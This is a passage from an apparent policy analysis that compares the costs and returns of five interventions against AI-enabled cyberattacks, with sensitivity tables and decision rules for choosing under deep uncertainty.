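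The fund is the cheapest. The other four cost $200 million to $300 million each, and their ranges overlap too much to rank them. The restriction is the fastest and rewrites are the slowest. Early access probably works sooner than the fund, but the fund's hiring could go quickly or the early-access partners could be slow.

Rewrites avert the most harm in total over ten years. The device order, restriction and early access are effectively tied, averting $150 million to $200 million each. The fund comes last mainly because it is small and runs for only one year. If a government renewed it every year for ten years, it would avert about $710 million, slightly more than the rewrites, but it would cost $600 million, three times as much as they do.

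The fund's lead over early access is more certain than the ranges suggest. The two estimates share most of their assumptions, including the substitution rate, the share of flaws found and the share of users who install patches in time, so an error in any of these affects both. The fund would fall behind if its 100 projects accounted for less than about 14% of losses from flaws, instead of the assumed 30%, or if maintainers fixed less than 24% of the flaws reported to them, instead of the assumed 50%.

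One step in a program can return much more per dollar than the whole program. If the device order's $8 million login-page step takes a month, it returns about $1.15 per dollar in the first year, more than any complete program in the table.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows harm averted per dollar over ten years after a single change.

| Assumption changed | Early access | Open-source fund | Rewrites | Device order | Restriction |
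|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $1.25 | $3.40 | $0.67 | $0.90 |
| A quarter of users install patches in time, not half | $0.30 | $0.63 | $3.40 | $0.67 | $0.90 |
| Attackers get an open-weight equivalent in three months, but the restriction lasts six | $0.60 | $1.25 | $3.40 | $0.67 | $0.45 |
| Substitution is 80% for every intervention | $0.24 | $0.50 | $1.35 | $0.33 | $0.90 |
| Rewrites cost $11 a line | $0.60 | $1.25 | $1.04 | $0.67 | $0.90 |
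| Others would make the same rewrites two years later | $0.60 | $1.25 | $1.13 | $0.67 | $0.90 |
| The device order cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point | $0.60 | $1.25 | $3.40 | $4.00 | $0.90 |
| Only the government's costs count | No public cost | $1.25 | $9.00 | $3.33 | No public cost |

Slow patch installation lowers the returns on the fund and early access. The fund ranks below the restriction once fewer than 36% of at-risk users install patches in time. This could easily happen, since the share would fall from 50% to 34% if installation slowed in proportion to the latest drop in Verizon's data on fixing known exploited flaws. The return on rewrites depends instead on the assumption that 30% of users adopt the new code. Halving that share would cut the return to $1.70, which would still be the highest.

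**A short open-weight lag** matters less than the public debate suggests, provided the developer lifts the restriction when it stops being useful. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after three months and the restriction ends then, the benefit falls to $90 million and the cost to about $110 million. The return is 82 cents per dollar, compared with 90 cents for a six-month lag. If the developer keeps the restriction for all six months, users bear its cost for the last three without getting any protection from it.

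Some estimates of the lag are much longer than AISI's four to seven months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to match the strongest American models in slightly less than a year, if it has not done so already. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for attacks. This is a good reason to expect high substitution for simple attacks, but a weaker one for new browser exploits.

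If **substitution is high**, the restriction moves into second place, because its estimate already assumes that 80% of the blocked harm returns. With that much substitution, only rewrites pay for themselves at the lower baseline.

Whether rewrites rank first depends largely on the cost of checking them. The central estimate assumes that the program completes half of its planned 100 million lines, so its $98 million budget amounts to about $2 a line. At more than roughly $9 a line, rewrites rank below the fund, and Google's work on giflib may have cost $11 to $33 a line.

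Published cost figures are even further apart. Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 each. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of a million lines per engineer per month, which is less than two cents a line at a salary of $200,000 a year. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to think a few engineers could modernize multi-million-line systems in months. Neither figure is a good forecast, because the $1,000 figure describes work without AI and the two-cent figure is only a target.

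Cheaper checking would help rewrites most by letting the program finish more libraries. Finishing all of them would double the return to about $6.75. But cheaper checking also makes it more likely that someone else would do the work anyway, and rewrites rank above the fund only if they give users at least 2.2 years of protection they would not otherwise have had. Discounting later benefits by 5% a year also narrows the lead, because it reduces the return on rewrites from $3.40 to about $2.40.

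Almost any of the five interventions could rank first if the ranking counts **rare disasters**. The device order would overtake rewrites if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by about 0.4 percentage points for two years and the other measures had no effect on that chance. For a $1 trillion attack, 0.04 points would be enough, and nobody could observe such a small change.

Past cyberattacks are of little help in estimating these probabilities. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that WannaCry, a 2017 computer worm, cost up to $10 billion. Matthew van der Merwe's study of the US power grid, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* research, considers a week-long blackout affecting about 100 million people. That would be 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

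Forecasts are the main alternative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, or about 4% a year. The forecast includes events unrelated to hacking, so cutting the annual chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 0.4 points would mean preventing at least a tenth of all the events in the forecast. A device order covering 20,000 organizations probably could not do that, though it might achieve the smaller cut needed if the disaster were larger.

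Counting only public money makes early access and the restriction look free, because developers, partners and users pay for them. It also moves the device order above the fund in the ranking, since the government pays only $60 million of the order's $300 million cost. The programs' total cost to society stays the same. If the government paid the owners' bills through grants, its spending would reach about $700 million in the first year, and the return would fall to 29 cents per dollar.

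Counting private costs more fully can also change the ranking. If installing one of the fund's patches took website owners $50 million worth of time, the fund's return would fall from $1.25 to 68 cents, below the restriction's. Early access would need a similar correction because it also produces patches that people have to install.

### How the interventions affect one another

Each estimate is for one intervention on its own, without the other four. In practice, early access depends on a restriction for its head start. If its entire $150 million benefit would disappear without one, adding a restriction to an existing early-access program would avert $330 million, or $1.65 per dollar, and the restriction would rank above the fund. Even if only half of the $150 million depended on the restriction, the return would be about $1.28 per dollar. Together, the two programs cost $450 million and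 avert $330 million, or 73 cents per dollar.

Finding flaws and fixing them depend on each other in a similar way. Majumdar and Chavan model a race between a defender and an attacker to find a flaw. The attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate passes a threshold. That threshold is higher for more valuable targets and lower when searching costs the attacker more. Below it, the chance of a successful attack is:

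1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate ÷ threshold)

If the product of the discovery and repair rates is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker has a 50% chance. Doubling either rate cuts that to 29%, and doubling both cuts it to zero. The first improvement removes 21 percentage points and the second removes 29, so a defender who has already sped up discovery gains more from faster repair than one who has not. If AI then halved the attacker's search costs, the threshold would double and the chance would return to 29%.

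Open-source projects have already run into this limit. Anthropic says that by May 2026 some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. 1,000 reports lead to 120 patches at the 12% fix rate seen in Project Glasswing and 500 at the 50% rate assumed for the fund, so paying maintainers can roughly quadruple the number of patches from the same scan.

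Some of the interventions interfere with each other. The US order of June 12, a restriction, interrupted early access. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than limiting who gets the best models. The central estimate is also higher for the fund, at $1.25 per dollar, than for the restriction, at 90 cents, but that gap is tiny compared with the ranges. Widening early access can also weaken a restriction. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that attackers might hack the chosen defenders to get the model, and every added organization is another possible target.

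Simple overlap is a smaller problem. The fund and the rewriting program might work on the same libraries, but the fund removes only about 5% of the losses it targets, so about 95% would remain for rewrites to reduce.

### What the next dollar buys

An intervention with a high average return may not return as much on additional money. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of an accepted fix into the costs of finding a suspected flaw, checking it, preparing a patch with supporting evidence, and getting the patch through the maintainer's review.

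Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws at $10 each, and checking each one costs $200 (all figures are invented). Half are real, and each real flaw needs $1,000 of work on a patch and $400 of the maintainer's time. The total is $910,000, or $1,820 per fix. A free model would save $20 per fix, while halving the work on patches would save $500.

Diminishing returns can change which program should get the next dollar. Suppose doubling any program's budget raises its benefit by only a quarter, and a funder who has already spent $200 million on rewrites has $60 million left. Spending it on more rewrites would avert another $59 million in losses, while spending it on the open-source fund would avert $75 million, even though the rewrites' average return is nearly three times as high. If doubling the rewriting budget raised its benefit by more than about a third, more rewrites would be the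 better choice.

The next table compares three ways to spend the full $260 million across three possible futures. In the last future, attackers' methods change so quickly that any protection is worthless after a year.

| Use of $260 million | Rewrites give six years of protection | Others would make the same rewrites two years later | Only the first year counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on rewrites | $734 million | $245 million | $0 |
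| All on the fund | $120 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| $200 million on rewrites, $60 million on the fund | $750 million | $300 million | $38 million |

Nobody has good evidence for how likely each future is, so a funder can't reliably calculate which option has the highest average result.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Economists call this deep uncertainty, and much of the research on it concerns climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. Under the max-min rule, the funder picks the option with the best worst case. Here the funder would spend everything on the fund, which averts at least $60 million in every future. According to the paper, this rule is often too conservative. In this example, the funder gains $22 million over the mixed budget in the worst future but gives up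 $630 million in the best one.

The min-max regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each future, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is $60 million for rewrites, $630 million for the fund and $22 million for the mixed budget, so the rule picks the mixed budget. It still does if the table includes a fourth future in which nobody adopts the rewrites, though the mixed budget's largest shortfall rises to $45 million. Neither rule can account for a future the analyst left out.

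Changing the numbers does not test the formula itself. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several economic models without assigning a probability to each, but the five estimates here all come from one formula that multiplies averages. The formula leaves out the threshold at which attackers give up in Majumdar and Chavan's model, and the point at which a growing backlog lets attacks multiply in the model by Cosandal and colleagues. A program that looks poor in the formula could be valuable if it pushed defenders past such a threshold.

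Even people who agree on the facts can rank the programs differently. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, treats disagreement about values as a separate problem from uncertainty about outcomes. A dollar stolen from a bank and a dollar lost while a hospital turns away patients count equally in the tables above. A government that gave more weight to the hospital could reasonably prefer the device order despite its return of 67 cents.

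A small organization can choose well without a full ranking. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) describes approaches, such as robust design and contingency planning, that work without precise forecasts and suit people with limited resources. For example, a water utility can remove an unneeded login page without knowing how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier or how much cybercrime costs the world.

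A large funder will find the tables most useful for identifying the numbers that would change a decision. Whether to finance the fund depends heavily on whether maintainers fix more than a quarter of reported flaws, and whether to finance rewrites depends on whether checked code costs less than about $9 a line. A funder can measure both in a pilot. Yearly loss totals would be a much poorer test, because early access would reduce them by only 0.15% even at the lower baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect gradual increases caused by AI, so the data are unlikely to reveal a reduction that small.
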